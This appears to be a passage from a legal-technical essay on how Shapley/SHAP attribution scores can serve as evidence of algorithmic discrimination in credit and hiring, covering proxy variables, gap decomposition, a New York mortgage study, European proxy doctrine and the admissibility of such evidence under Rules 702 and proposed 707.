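The card that gives 50 points for debt and 50 for membership is an easier case. Debt and membership were each enough for rejection, so neither was a but-for cause. In models where a characteristic can only push towards rejection, a positive share of the decision for that characteristic means that some combination of the applicant's own characteristics is enough for rejection with it but not without it. This is close to the ordinary idea of a decision with two motives, so dividing the decision is more useful for mixed-motive claims than for showing but-for causation. How courts define causation affects these claims, and *Counterfactual Causation* (Bavli, 2018) applies its account of causation to whether the law should permit mixed-motive cases at all.

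A non-zero score for the points still doesn't prove that the model counted the attribute against this applicant. Suppose a card gives 0 points to a non-member with low debt, 20 to a member with low debt, and 60 to anyone with high debt. For a member with high debt, the group score is

$$\phi_{\text{group}}=\tfrac12(20-0)+\tfrac12(60-60)=10$$

and debt gets 50. These are exactly the scores that the original card produces. But here the applicant would have 60 points whether or not she belonged to the group. The whole 10 comes from the calculation's visit to a member with low debt, who is somebody else. The employer's card penalises some members, which may help other claimants and may cast doubt on a manager who testifies that it ignored race. It did not penalise her.

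An expert in a motivating-factor case should therefore still run the flip test, but report the change in points as well as the change in the decision. On the original card, removing membership takes 10 points off the applicant with high debt, even though the employer would still reject her. On this last card, it takes off none. On the interacting card, where the score was zero, it changes the total by 20 points. If the test shows that the attribute moved the points against the applicant, she has the evidence she needs that it contributed, and if the total also crosses the threshold, she has evidence of but-for causation too.

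## When the protected attribute is not an input

A lender that wants to avoid lawsuits usually keeps race and sex out of its model. An expert examining such a model can't run a flip test on race or compute an attribution score for it, because race is not an input. Adding a race column to the data would not help, because interventional SHAP would give it zero for every applicant, even if the other inputs gave the model much the same information.

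### How another input can stand in for race

Fagan, in *Proxy Discrimination After Students For Fair Admissions*, gives the example of a lending algorithm that ignores race but rejects applicants who attended a particular high school, which may correlate closely with race. It is hard to settle whether the school counts as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, a California Law Review article, calls the definition of a proxy "far from obvious".

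*What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) compares researchers' definitions of the term and breaks them into separate facts that an expert could check. An input has capacity if someone could work out the protected attribute from it. The model uses the input if changing it can change the output. The case for calling the input a proxy is stronger if that use causes the outputs to differ between groups, or if the model uses the input because of its capacity.

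An input's capacity to predict race is a poor test of whether it is a proxy, because almost every input correlates at least slightly with race. Capacity also varies with the population. Tschantz imagines an input that tracks the protected attribute closely in Atlanta but not across Georgia. An expert should therefore measure capacity among the lender's own applicants. Inputs can also predict an attribute better in combination. For example, the language someone speaks at home is much better evidence of whether they are an immigrant once you know which country they live in.

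An input with capacity can get into a model on purpose or by accident. Banks that practised redlining sometimes made the substitution deliberately, refusing loans in neighbourhoods they chose because of who lived there. A developer can also end up relying on a proxy without thinking about race, because training software uses whatever improves its predictions. In an example from the legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz, which Tschantz quotes, membership of a Facebook group helps an insurer predict claims because it carries information about genetic predispositions to cancer. Membership would probably stop being useful if the insurer's model took those predispositions into account.

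Other inputs correlate with a group but predict the outcome in their own right. A genetic test for the sickle-cell variant correlates with race, but Tschantz thinks it would be odd to call it a proxy for race in a model that predicts sickle-cell anaemia. High debt in a lending model may be similar if it predicts default about equally well within each racial group.

### Dividing a gap between groups

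Attribution can at least locate the inputs that produce a difference between groups. Because each applicant's scores add up to the model's output (less a constant), an expert can average each input's score within each group and subtract:

$$\text{gap}=\sum_j\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[\phi_j\mid\text{member}]-\mathbb{E}[\phi_j\mid\text{non-member}]\Bigr)$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the attribution score of input $j$. An expert would use these scores to split the earlier 12-point gap into 8 points from debt and 4 from postcode.

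*Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, a tutorial for the SHAP software, applies SHAP to 10,000 simulated loan applicants, about half of them women. Men and women had the same true risk of default. When the simulation understated women's income by up to $30,000, the model predicted a higher risk for women, and SHAP correctly attributed the gap to reported income. But SHAP would give the same result if women really did earn less. In the first case the lender should correct its data, while in the second it may be able to justify using income as a predictor. Distinguishing the two cases requires evidence of the applicants' actual incomes.

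The decomposition can also misidentify the source of a gap. In another run, the simulation recorded 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men as defaulters, although the true rates were equal. The model could not reproduce this false difference until it received a shopping score that correlated with sex. The decomposition then attributed the gap to the shopping score, although the score was accurate and the default records were wrong. When the simulation also understated women's job histories, the two errors roughly cancelled out, leaving no overall gap, but the decomposition still showed both. An expert who finds no overall gap should run the decomposition anyway, since some women may still be worse off.

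### Whether attribution patterns reveal the group

Jain, Reddy and Ghosh (2020), in *Biased Models Have Biased Explanations*, tested whether a model produced equal outcomes by checking whether the protected attribute's own SHAP value was close to zero. Mougan, State and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Demographic Parity*, give a counterexample in which this test fails even with conditional SHAP.

In a lending example, a model gives half of group A 40 risk points and the other half 60, while it gives half of group B 30 points and the other half 70. It calculates these points from a single input other than group membership. Both groups average 50 points, so learning someone's group does not change their expected score, and group membership gets an attribution of zero under both versions of SHAP. But a lender that refuses anyone with 65 points or more would refuse half of group B and nobody in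 group A.

Mougan and colleagues propose using the attribution scores of all the other inputs instead. An expert calculates these scores for each applicant and trains a second model, called an inspector, to predict the applicant's group from them. The expert then measures how often the inspector ranks a randomly chosen member of the group above a randomly chosen non-member. A result of 0.5 is no better than chance.

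They prove that if the attribution scores are statistically independent of group membership, the model's outputs are too. The reverse is not true. Suppose a scorecard gives 10 points for living in a postcode where every group member and no one else lives, and 10 points for holding a type of bank account that every non-member and no member has. Everyone totals 10 points, so the totals are the same for both groups, but the inspector can identify every member by seeing which input earned the points.

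In one simulation, an input correlated with the group, but the model had no reason to use it. The inspector performed close to chance, while a test based on the raw inputs gave a false positive. With US census records, the inspector found differences between racial groups that a comparison of predicted incomes missed, and education was a major source of these differences.

Mougan and colleagues call their standard "equal treatment", which a court could easily confuse with the absence of disparate treatment. Suppose a credit scorecard uses only debt and gives everyone with the same debt the same points. If members of the protected group have more debt on average, their attribution scores for debt will be higher, and the inspector, a classifier that predicts group membership from those scores, will do better than chance. On a scorecard that only adds points, the attribution scores are the inputs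 multiplied by fixed weights, so the inspector detects that the groups differ on something the scorecard uses. An expert can use that result to decide where to investigate, but nearly every lender would fail the test.

### Training the model with and without the attribute

A more direct way to test whether an input is standing in for race is to include race in training and see how the input's weight changes. *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning* (Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra, 2022) shows that removing a protected attribute before training can increase the influence of inputs that correlate with it.

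Suppose a lender trains a model to copy its loan officers' old risk ratings. The officers gave 50 points for high debt and 10 for belonging to a protected group. Half the applicants are members. Eighty per cent of members live in certain flagged postcodes, as do 20 per cent of non-members, and debt is unrelated to either fact. With the group column, the software learns the officers' rule and gives the postcodes no weight. Without it, the software gives a flagged postcode

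$$10\times(0.8-0.2)=6\text{ points}$$

because 80 per cent of the people in flagged postcodes are members, compared with 20 per cent elsewhere.

| How the lender builds the model | Debt | Group | Flagged postcode | Average gap between groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains with the group column | 50 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Removes the column before training | 50 | – | 6 | 3.6 |
| Trains with the column, then averages it out | 50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

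The second model reproduces part of the officers' discrimination, but against a slightly different set of people. It penalises non-members who live in the flagged postcodes and doesn't penalise members who live elsewhere. The rise from 0 to 6 is good evidence that postcode serves as a proxy for group membership. Debt keeps its 50 points in both models, so the same test gives no reason to think that debt is also a proxy.

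The last row shows the remedy that Grabowicz and colleagues propose. The lender trains with the attribute, then averages each person's output over all the values the attribute could take. Here everyone gets the same 5 points for group membership. They tested the method with logistic regression, a fairly simple kind of model, on criminal records, German credit data and census data. It removed the influence of race or sex without increasing the influence of the inputs most correlated with them. Most of the other methods they tried produced smaller gaps between groups, but either used the protected attribute or changed the influence of correlated inputs, and were often less accurate.

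A claimant in a disparate impact case could offer a model trained on race as a less discriminatory alternative. The lender may reply that such training exposes it to a claim under *Ricci*, the firefighters' case. But the finished formula gives nobody points for race, so a white applicant would find it harder to challenge than a model that adds points for being Black.

Tschantz describes a weakness in comparing weights with and without the attribute. If an input matches the attribute perfectly, some training methods split the weight evenly between them, and others may give all of it to either one. The weight on a postcode flag that matched the group exactly might fall only from 10 points to 5, or not fall at all, when the expert added the group column. An expert should retrain the model several times on different samples and report how much the weights vary.

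### When the expert has to estimate race

Gap decomposition, the inspector and the retraining test all require the expert to know who belongs to which group. Outside mortgage lending, American lenders often don't have this information, so experts estimate race from surnames and addresses. If the mistakes are unrelated to who gets refused, they shrink the gap:

$$\text{observed gap}=(a-b)\times\text{true gap}$$

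Here $a$ is the share of people labelled as members who are members, and $b$ is the share of people labelled as non-members who are members. Suppose the lender refuses 30 per cent of members and 20 per cent of non-members. If $a$ is 0.8 and $b$ is 0.1, the expert will see refusal rates of 28 and 21 per cent, a gap of 7 percentage points instead of 10.

Address-based estimates of group membership can also exaggerate a gap, because the lender's model may use the same addresses. Suppose the lender refuses everyone in the flagged postcodes and nobody else, and so refuses 80 per cent of members and 20 per cent of non-members, a gap of 60 points. An expert who labels everyone in those postcodes a member, and everyone else a non-member, will report a gap of 100 points, because the labels and the refusals both depend on postcode.

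The same overlap can spoil the other tests. If race was estimated from the postcode, an inspector can easily guess the estimate from the postcode's attribution score, and in a retraining test the model could rely on either of two almost identical columns. The best safeguard is a sample of applicants who have reported their own race, which lets the expert measure errors in the estimates separately for applicants the lender refused and those it approved.

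More sophisticated estimates of the protected attribute may not solve the problem. Diana et al. (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, study estimates that developers can use to train fairer models when the real attribute is missing. An estimate that is good enough for training may still be too inaccurate to show how one lender treated one group.

### A racial gap in New York mortgages

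Mortgage lenders do report applicants' race to the government, so researchers can study the racial gap in refusals without estimating race from addresses. *Decomposing Discrimination*, published in March 2026, used 89,465 applications for conventional home-purchase mortgages in New York State in 2022, 82,721 from white applicants and 6,744 from Black applicants. Lenders refused 9.5 per cent of the white applicants and 17.0 per cent of the Black applicants.

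The study assumes that race can affect a decision directly or through four financial facts: the ratio of debt to income, the size of the loan relative to the property's value, income and credit score. It treats the average income and minority share of the neighbourhood as background conditions. The direct effect is

$$\iint\bigl[\mu(1,m,w)-\mu(0,m,w)\bigr]\,dF(m\mid A=0,w)\,dF(w)$$

where $\mu$ is the refusal rate, 1 stands for Black and 0 for white, $m$ is the applicant's finances and $w$ is the neighbourhood. In other words, it gives both groups the finances of white applicants from the same kind of neighbourhood and compares the refusal rates. The indirect effect keeps race fixed as Black and changes the finances from those typical of white applicants to those typical of Black applicants.

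Using a sample of 30,000 applications, the study estimated a direct effect of 1.9 percentage points and an indirect effect of 6.1. Debt relative to income accounted for 2.4 points of the indirect effect, credit score for 1.6, income for 1.4 and loan size for 0.7. The study also trained a tree model on the records, with race as an input, and SHAP attributed 0.8 points to race. The study concludes that SHAP understates direct discrimination.

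The figures do not establish that, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the direct effect runs from 0.1 to 3.6 points, which includes 0.8. According to the study, the financial inputs absorb the indirect effect. This explains why the score for race leaves out the 6.1 points, but not why it would fall below 1.9, since the direct effect also compares people with the same finances.

The study does not describe how it averaged the SHAP scores, and the method could matter more. Suppose a model simply added 1.9 points if an applicant was Black. A Black applicant's SHAP score for race, measured against all applicants, would be about 1.8. The usual global figure, which drops the minus signs and averages over everyone, would be only 0.26, because Black applicants made fewer than 8 per cent of the applications. An expert who compares a SHAP figure with a causal effect needs to make sure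 that both describe the difference between a Black and a white applicant.

The causal estimates have a more serious problem. The study says its method works even if a hidden factor affects both applicants' finances and lenders' decisions, but such a factor can make an assumption in its proof false. The proof assumes that the outcomes of people who had certain finances are a reliable guide to how others of the same race and neighbourhood would fare with those finances.

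Suppose half of each racial group has family wealth, which the records leave out. All Black applicants have high debt, and so does everyone without family wealth. Everyone else has low debt. The lender ignores race and refuses everyone without family wealth and no one else. All the white applicants with high debt lack family wealth, so the lender refuses all of them but only half of the Black applicants with high debt. Comparing people with equal debt would suggest that being Black reduced the chance of refusal by 50 percentage points, although race had no direct effect.

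The records contain no credit scores, so the study inferred them from interest rates when loans were approved and from the stated reasons for refusal when they were not. If some lenders used credit history as a pretext for refusing Black applicants, that discrimination could appear as an effect of credit scores. The neighbourhood figures also depend on the debatable choice to keep neighbourhood separate from the financial facts. If race affects where people live, neighbourhood belongs with those facts, and the study acknowledges that moving it there would increase the indirect effect and reduce the direct one.

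The study estimates that a hidden factor could eliminate the 1.9 points if it were associated with both race and refusal by a risk ratio of 1.68. For the bottom of the confidence interval, the same formula gives about 1.1. A disparate treatment case should not rest on a direct effect this sensitive to hidden factors, even before a court considers intent.

The study too readily equates the direct effect with disparate treatment and the indirect effect with disparate impact. The records combine many lenders, so the direct effect cannot show any one lender's purpose. It also includes the influence of anything the records omit, such as savings, so it may not reflect race entering the decision. The indirect effect alone would not establish disparate impact, because a claimant would also have to identify a particular lender's practice and answer the lender's justification for it. The same analysis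 of one lender's full files, with real credit scores, would be much more useful.

Yu, Park and Moon (2026), in *PopResume*, try to divide the indirect effect of race or sex further, separating the part that runs through education and experience from the part that runs through name and address. Because changing one set of facts can alter the effect of changing the other, they average the effects from changing them in both orders, as the Shapley value does. They built about 60,800 artificial résumés from US population statistics, had eight AI models score them, and found discrimination patterns that the overall difference in scores concealed.

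This is closer to the legal distinction, but the researchers decide which facts go on each side. Yu and colleagues classify education as a business necessity, but the employer in *Griggs*, the case that created disparate impact liability, lost because it could not show that requiring a high-school diploma for certain jobs was related to job performance. Yu and colleagues also assume that first names depend only on sex and age, so their résumés cannot capture the effect of a first name that sounds Black.

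### When reliance on a proxy suggests intent

American law has long distinguished an input that correlates with a protected attribute from one that somebody chose because of the correlation. In *Hazen Paper v. Biggins* (1993), a company dismissed a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension would have vested. The Supreme Court held that dismissing someone to avoid paying a pension is not by itself age discrimination, because pension rights depended on years of service and a younger worker can have served longer than an older one. But the Court left open a claim against an employer that targets workers close to vesting because it assumes they are old. Regulation B's new commentary on intentional proxies draws a similar line for lenders.

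| Why the input affects the score | Evidence for that explanation | Likely American claim |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody chose it for its link to the group | Design records, timing, or a large weight that does not improve accuracy | Disparate treatment |
| Software used it because of its link to the group | Its weight falls when the expert adds the protected attribute | Disparate impact, where the statute allows it |
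| It predicts the outcome within each group | Its weight stays about the same, and it remains accurate within each group | Disparate impact, with a better chance that the defendant can justify it |

Accuracy is useful evidence because standard training software mostly selects inputs that improve predictions. Tschantz points out that a developer who wants a model to rely on any other input will usually need to build the model by hand or use unusual software. If a postcode flag has a large weight but the model is just as accurate without it, the lender should have to explain why the flag is there.

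One possible innocent explanation is that another input contains the same information, so removing either one does no harm. The claimant should therefore ask for the training code and the list of inputs the developer considered, which may show whether someone forced the model to use the flag.

The timing of a change to the model can be even more persuasive. Suppose a lender's lawyers remove race from the model in March, and in April a developer adds the names of applicants' high schools, which brings refusal rates for Black applicants back to their old level. Under *Arlington Heights* (1977), a court looking for a discriminatory purpose can consider the sequence of events that led to a decision. An attribution score would show that the schools now affected the results, and the developer's messages might show the reason for adding them.

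Without evidence like this, the rise from 0 to 6 points in the postcode example supports only a disparate impact claim. It shows that the software found a substitute for group membership, but it doesn't show that anyone wanted it to. If the lender learned of this and kept the model, the claimant has a better argument, but *Feeney* and the *Mobley* ruling still require more than knowledge.

The requirement gives lenders a reason not to investigate their models. Tschantz reports a proposal by the legal scholars Grimmelmann and Westreich that would reduce this incentive in employment cases. Once a claimant had shown a disparate impact, the employer would have to prove that its model's scores explain job performance rather than merely correlate with it. An employer that could not explain why a proxy predicted good work would lose, regardless of what it knew.

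### When European law treats a proxy as the attribute

A European claimant may be able to allege direct discrimination without showing that anyone chose the proxy deliberately. European courts already treat pregnancy and sex-based pension ages as equivalent to sex. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in 1976 that excluding pregnancy from a disability plan was not sex discrimination, and Congress amended Title VII to reverse that result.

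*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a claimant might extend the European rule to an algorithm. The claimant must show that the input is inextricably linked to the protected attribute and that the model used it in a way that led to worse treatment. Attribution helps only with the second part. An expert can look for an input with a high attribution score, change it and run the model again. The input need not be the only or main cause, but it must have significantly influenced the outcome.

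British courts treat a criterion as direct discrimination only if everyone it disadvantages has the protected attribute, although it need not disadvantage everyone who has it. The Court of Justice has gone further. In *WABE* (2021), it held that a workplace ban on all visible signs of belief was not direct discrimination, since anyone may hold a belief, but that a ban on large, conspicuous signs could be, because some religions require head coverings. The second ban would not be direct discrimination under the British test, because it would also apply to someone wearing a large political badge.

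Weerts and colleagues suggest that a but-for question explains most of the cases. A same-sex couple in a country that allows only opposite-sex marriage could say that they would be married but for their sexual orientation. If a credit model penalised them for being unmarried, they would have a strong argument for direct discrimination. On this view, the protected attribute itself must account for the person's position, and a high correlation with it isn't enough. Weerts and colleagues acknowledge that no court has stated the rule in these terms, so a claimant should plead indirect discrimination as well.

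An ordinary correlation test can miss a close link between an input and a protected attribute. Weerts and colleagues examined US census records for 48,842 people, which included a column for each person's relationship to the head of the household. All but one of the 19,716 people listed as husbands were men, and all but three of the 2,331 listed as wives were women. Yet the overall association between the column and sex was only 0.271 on a scale from 0 to 1, because categories such as "own child" apply to both sexes. A model that deducted points for "wife" would almost certainly be using an inseparable proxy for sex, so an expert should examine each category separately.

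In the same records, all 23 people from Laos were listed as Asian or Pacific Islander. This is a much weaker basis for a claim, partly because the sample is tiny. The Court of Justice also held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin. In that case, a Danish lender had asked a customer born in Bosnia for extra identification.

Inputs that reveal little about a protected attribute individually may be inseparable from it when combined. Weerts and colleagues imagine a school that used to admit only boys. Its recent graduates may be men or women, but anyone above a certain age who attended it must be a man. An expert can search for such combinations by training a model to predict sex from the lender's inputs. A search through thousands of combinations will also find some that correlate with sex by chance, so the expert must check each one on new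 data and explain why the link exists. It is still uncertain how complicated a combination European courts will accept.

The flagged postcodes in the lending example would not qualify under either the British or the broader European test. A fifth of non-members live there, and a member could move elsewhere and still be a member. A European claimant would instead have to allege indirect discrimination. The lender would struggle to justify using postcode if the 6-point weight came from its own loan officers' discrimination.

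## Getting the score admitted as evidence

In an American federal court, the judge decides whether a jury may hear an expert's attribution analysis. If the judge excludes the analysis, the case often ends, because the claimant may have no other evidence of how the model works or how it treated a group.

### Relevance and reliability

Under Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, evidence is relevant if it makes a fact that matters to the case even slightly more or less probable. An attribution score of 10 for race is relevant to a disparate treatment claim against the hypothetical lender because the score makes it more likely that the lender's formula treated members of the group differently.

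Expert testimony must meet the stricter requirements of Rule 702. The side offering it must show that it will help the jury, that it rests on sufficient facts or data, that it comes from reliable methods, and that the expert applied those methods reliably to the case. Since December 2023, the rule has stated expressly that the judge must find each requirement "more likely than not" satisfied. Judge Jesse Furman (2026), who chairs the committee that drafts changes to the federal evidence rules, explains in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that many courts and litigants had been treating these requirements as questions of weight for the jury instead of conditions for admitting the testimony.

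The Ninth Circuit, which hears appeals from the court handling *Mobley v. Workday*, took a similar approach in *Engilis v. Monsanto* (2025). It held that Rule 702 creates no presumption in favour of admitting expert testimony, and it upheld the exclusion of testimony from a doctor who had not reliably ruled out obesity as a cause of the claimant's cancer. An expert who attributes a refusal to race should expect similar questions about other possible causes.

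The judge does not have to agree with the expert's conclusion. Two experts who choose different baselines for good reasons can both testify.

The claimant does not have to show that the lender's model is reliable. She offers her 60 risk points as a record of what the lender did, and they are just as useful to her if the model predicts default badly. But her expert's account of how the model reached 60 must be reliable. If the lender offers the same 60 points as proof that she was a bad risk, it has to show that the model is reliable.

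### The Daubert factors

In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge can ask about an expert's method: whether anyone can test it, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it goes wrong, what standards control its use and whether the field accepts it. *Kumho Tire v. Carmichael* (1999) extended the judge's duty to every kind of expert and stressed that the list is flexible.

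Attribution does well on testability if the expert states a precise claim. For example, the other side can run the model to check the claim that switching group membership adds 10 points to a particular applicant's score. "Race was important to the model" is too vague to check, because competent people could disagree about what would prove it wrong.

SHAP has no general error rate, so an expert who offers one is guessing. The software can compute SHAP values almost exactly, and those values can still mislead someone who uses them to predict what the model would do. Opposing counsel will cite the experiments by Bilodeau and colleagues, in which SHAP was close to random guessing at that task. The expert can answer with an error rate for the question in dispute. Suppose an independent analyst trains 200 models like the lender's but without group membership, adds a penalty for membership to half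 of them, and gives them all to the expert unlabelled. If the expert's procedure flags 96 of the 100 models with a penalty and 3 of the 100 without one, its miss rate is 4 per cent and its false-alarm rate is 3 per cent.

A perfect result would not prove an error rate of zero. If the procedure raises no false alarms in $n$ independent trials, the true rate could still, at 95 per cent confidence, be as high as

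$$1-0.05^{1/n}$$

which is about 3 per cent for 100 trials and 14 per cent for 20. The figures also apply only to penalties of the size the analyst planted. A procedure that finds 10-point penalties may miss penalties of 1 point.

Standards are the weakest factor. No professional body has issued binding rules on how to compute an attribution score for a court, and Sarpong and Commey's checklist is a proposal by two researchers. The software's default settings can change the score for race from 0 to 3. An expert can partly make up for the lack of standards by following a written plan and running the stability checks in full.

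Peer review helps both sides because the published research on Shapley values is extensive and includes proofs of their limits. But that research supports only the published methods, not a new "share of discrimination" that an expert invents for one lawsuit by rescaling SHAP scores.

Whether SHAP is generally accepted depends on what it is used for. Developers widely accept it as a way to find which inputs affect a model's output, but they have not agreed that it can establish whether a model discriminated, and they still disagree about how to treat correlated inputs. That dispute could be a bigger obstacle to admission in states such as New York and Illinois, whose courts follow the older *Frye* test and ask mainly whether the relevant field accepts the method. An expert in those states should describe the method narrowly, for example as a calculation of how a model's output responds to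 its inputs.

*Daubert* also requires expert testimony to fit the disputed issue. In the Court's example, an expert on the phases of the moon could help a jury decide whether a night was dark but not, without further evidence, whether someone behaved irrationally that night. Similarly, when a lender offers a zero attribution score for race from a model without a race column, the score fits the question of whether the formula uses race as an input, but not a claim that the lender chose postcodes as a substitute.

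### From the calculation to the inference

A judge may find the calculation reliable and still exclude the expert's opinion based on it. In *General Electric v. Joiner* (1997), an electrician with lung cancer blamed chemicals called PCBs, and his experts relied partly on studies of infant mice that had received massive doses. The Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of their testimony, saying that a judge may find "too great an analytical gap" between the data and the opinion.

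An expert may draw conclusions that the attribution doesn't support. For example, an expert may prove that race contributed 10 points and then testify that race caused the refusal, without checking whether removing those points would move the total across the threshold. Another may show that graduation year lowered a score and then call the tool biased against older workers, without any figures on how older workers fared. In each case, a judge can admit the first statement and exclude the second.

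The committee's official note to the 2023 amendment warns that jurors may be unable to tell when an expert's conclusion goes further than the method can support. A juror who hears that "half of the refusal was due to race" can't tell from that whether race changed the decision. Rule 403 also lets the judge exclude relevant evidence if its danger of misleading the jury substantially outweighs its value.

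Courts generally don't let experts state legal conclusions. A data scientist can testify that the model's output changed when the race entry changed, but the jury decides whether the lender discriminated or intended to. An expert in machine learning has no special knowledge of what the lender's managers were thinking.

### What courts have done with comparable experts

No discrimination ruling appears to have depended on SHAP, Shapley values or any other measure of a machine-learning model's feature importance, and no leading decision in another field settles whether SHAP satisfies Rule 702. The Copyright Royalty Judges, who set certain US music royalties, did rely partly on economists' Shapley analyses in their 2018 decision on streaming. But those economists were dividing money among companies that had to bargain with one another, and an administrative tribunal weighed their evidence without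 a jury. A lawyer can cite the decision to show that the mathematics is respectable, but not to show that it explains a credit model.

In *Matter of Weber* (2024), a New York case, a damages expert had checked his figures with Microsoft Copilot, a chatbot, but could not remember what he had asked it or explain how it worked. The judge asked Copilot the same question on three computers and got three slightly different answers. The court did not accept the chatbot's output as support for the expert's analysis, and it required lawyers to disclose such evidence in advance. SHAP scores estimated by sampling also vary between runs, but an expert who has kept the code and random seeds can reproduce every figure.

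The closest precedents concern statisticians' testimony in employment cases. In *Bazemore v. Friday* (1986), the Supreme Court said that leaving variables out of a pay regression normally affects its weight as evidence, not its admissibility, although some regressions are too incomplete to admit. Claimants still rely on that distinction, but under the amended Rule 702 they must first show that the analysis was probably reliable.

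Federal appeals courts have upheld the exclusion of expert evidence when the data or methods behind it were poor. In *EEOC v. Kaplan Higher Education* (2014), the agency alleged that an education company's credit checks screened out Black applicants. Its expert had no record of most applicants' race, so he had a team of raters guess it from driving-licence photographs. The Sixth Circuit called the method "tested by no one, and accepted only by the witness himself". The sample was also unrepresentative, because applicants in it had failed the credit check considerably more often than applicants overall.

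The same expert worked for the agency in *EEOC v. Freeman* (2015), which concerned an event-services company's background checks. The Fourth Circuit upheld the exclusion of his testimony because his database left out half of the company's branch offices and contained many coding errors, some of which he had introduced while making corrections. The agency lost both cases without a trial. Both courts objected to the data used in the calculation and did not reject the statistics of disparate impact. An attribution expert who runs a sound version of SHAP on misread inputs would have the same problem.

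*Karlo v. Pittsburgh Glass Works* (2017) had the opposite outcome. Workers in their fifties sued over layoffs, and their statistician compared several overlapping age groups. The trial judge excluded his testimony, partly because the analysis did not correct for running several tests. With five tests at the usual 5 per cent level, the chance of at least one false alarm can be as high as 25 per cent, so the standard correction requires each test to meet a 1 per cent level. The Third Circuit held that the judge had applied too strict a standard of reliability and sent the question back to the trial court.

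The point about repeated tests applies to a search for proxies. If an expert checks 40 inputs with a procedure that raises false alarms 3 per cent of the time, it will wrongly flag about one input on average. *Karlo* suggests that a court may admit the results even if the expert doesn't correct for this, but the expert can avoid the argument by retesting each flagged input on new data.

| Ruling | Problem with the expert's work | Result | Equivalent in an attribution analysis |
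|---|---|---|---|
| *Bazemore* | The regression omitted some variables | Normally a matter of weight | The expert left out a plausible baseline |
| *Kaplan* | Untested way of identifying race, unrepresentative sample | Excluded | Home-made estimates of applicants' race |
| *Freeman* | Missing offices and coding errors | Excluded | The wrong model version, or misread inputs |
| *Karlo* | No correction for several tests | Exclusion vacated | A search through many inputs for a proxy |

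The fourth column is an analogy, and a judge could disagree about which flaws to leave to cross-examination and which justify excluding the score. A poor baseline, for instance, is easy to expose in cross-examination if the expert also reports others. If the expert reports only that baseline and it doesn't match the legal comparison, the problem is one of fit, and the judge can exclude the score.

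### Proposed Rule 707

An expert who uses software to reach an opinion must satisfy Rule 702 for the whole opinion, including the part the software produced. Furman confirms that the rule applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. The drafting committee was instead worried about a party offering a machine's output without an expert, perhaps through an employee who merely "pressed the button".

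Suppose a lender's compliance officer prints a page from a monitoring dashboard that shows an attribution score of zero for race. The officer can testify that the page came from the company's system but can't say which version of SHAP the system runs or what baseline it uses. A certification under Rule 902(13) can authenticate the page, but it doesn't establish that the score is reliable.

The committee's first draft of Rule 707 would have applied Rule 702's requirements to any "machine-generated" evidence that a party offered without an expert, if it would count as expert testimony coming from a person. The committee chose not to amend Rule 702 itself because it had just changed that rule and did not want a special provision for machines in a rule that covers every expert. According to the law firm Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*, the public could comment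 on the draft from 15 August 2025 to 16 February 2026. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) held two hearings and received more than 70 written comments.

The Justice Department argued that the rule was unnecessary. Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports that the department's letter predicted problems "where few problems currently exist" and included a full-page diagram of the rules that already apply. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Counsels Rejection of Proposed New Federal Evidentiary Rule for AI* (2026) warns that the rule would encourage parties to bring unreliable machine evidence to trial. According to Proskauer, the American Association for Justice thought the draft too broad.

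Other testimony in the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Hearing* (2026) favored having a rule but objected that this one would require judges to translate language written for human experts "into the world of machines, models and algorithms". By contrast, Grimm and Grossman (2026) wrote to the committee that the rule would help with gaps in the current rules, and the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said that parties were already offering AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

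On 7 May 2026 the committee declined to move the rule forward. It prepared a new draft that uses the term "artificial intelligence" instead of "machine-generated" evidence. The draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output, but in exceptional circumstances a judge could accept other proof, such as convincing validation tests. The party offering the evidence would also have to give reasonable notice.

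The new draft might not cover the lender's dashboard. The draft defines artificial intelligence as a system that can "make predictions, recommendations or decisions". The credit model does that, but SHAP only divides up the model's output, so the lender could argue that an attribution score is ordinary arithmetic. The claimant has the stronger argument, because the software gets the score by running the credit model many times, which makes the score a product of the model too. A court could also avoid the question by requiring an expert under Rule 702, since a lay witness can hardly know why a complex model produced a result.

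The draft's explanatory note lists questions that are useful to an attribution expert, even though the rule wouldn't apply to one. The questions are whether the training data represents the population in the case, whether anyone has validated the process in similar conditions, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have had access. According to the note, a judge should usually exclude the output of a process nobody can explain, unless an expert shows how developers trained the system and that its error rate is low.

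The committee planned to consult technologists and lawyers before going further. It scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether it needs Rule 707 and a separate draft rule on deepfakes, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* by Lawyers for Civil Justice (LCJ). LCJ asked the committee to discuss whether a party can properly challenge AI evidence at trial when there is no expert to cross-examine. In its note, the committee accepts that this is a concern and suggests challenging the output with contrary reports or earlier inconsistent results. For example, if last month's dashboard gave race a score of 4 and the current one gives a different score, the claimant could show the jury both.

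Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI rules project. The committee could still revive Rule 707, but Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) calculated in May that the rule was more than three years from taking effect, so claimants suing now should plan for Rule 702.

### Courts that assess evidence freely

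Many European courts have no equivalent of the *Daubert* hearing. A German civil judge weighs evidence freely and usually appoints the expert, so a report that one party commissioned is treated mainly as part of that party's argument. In England and Wales, a civil court can limit expert evidence to what it reasonably needs and order both sides to share one expert. The expert's duty to the court overrides any duty to whoever pays. Employment tribunals are not bound by the strict rules of evidence.

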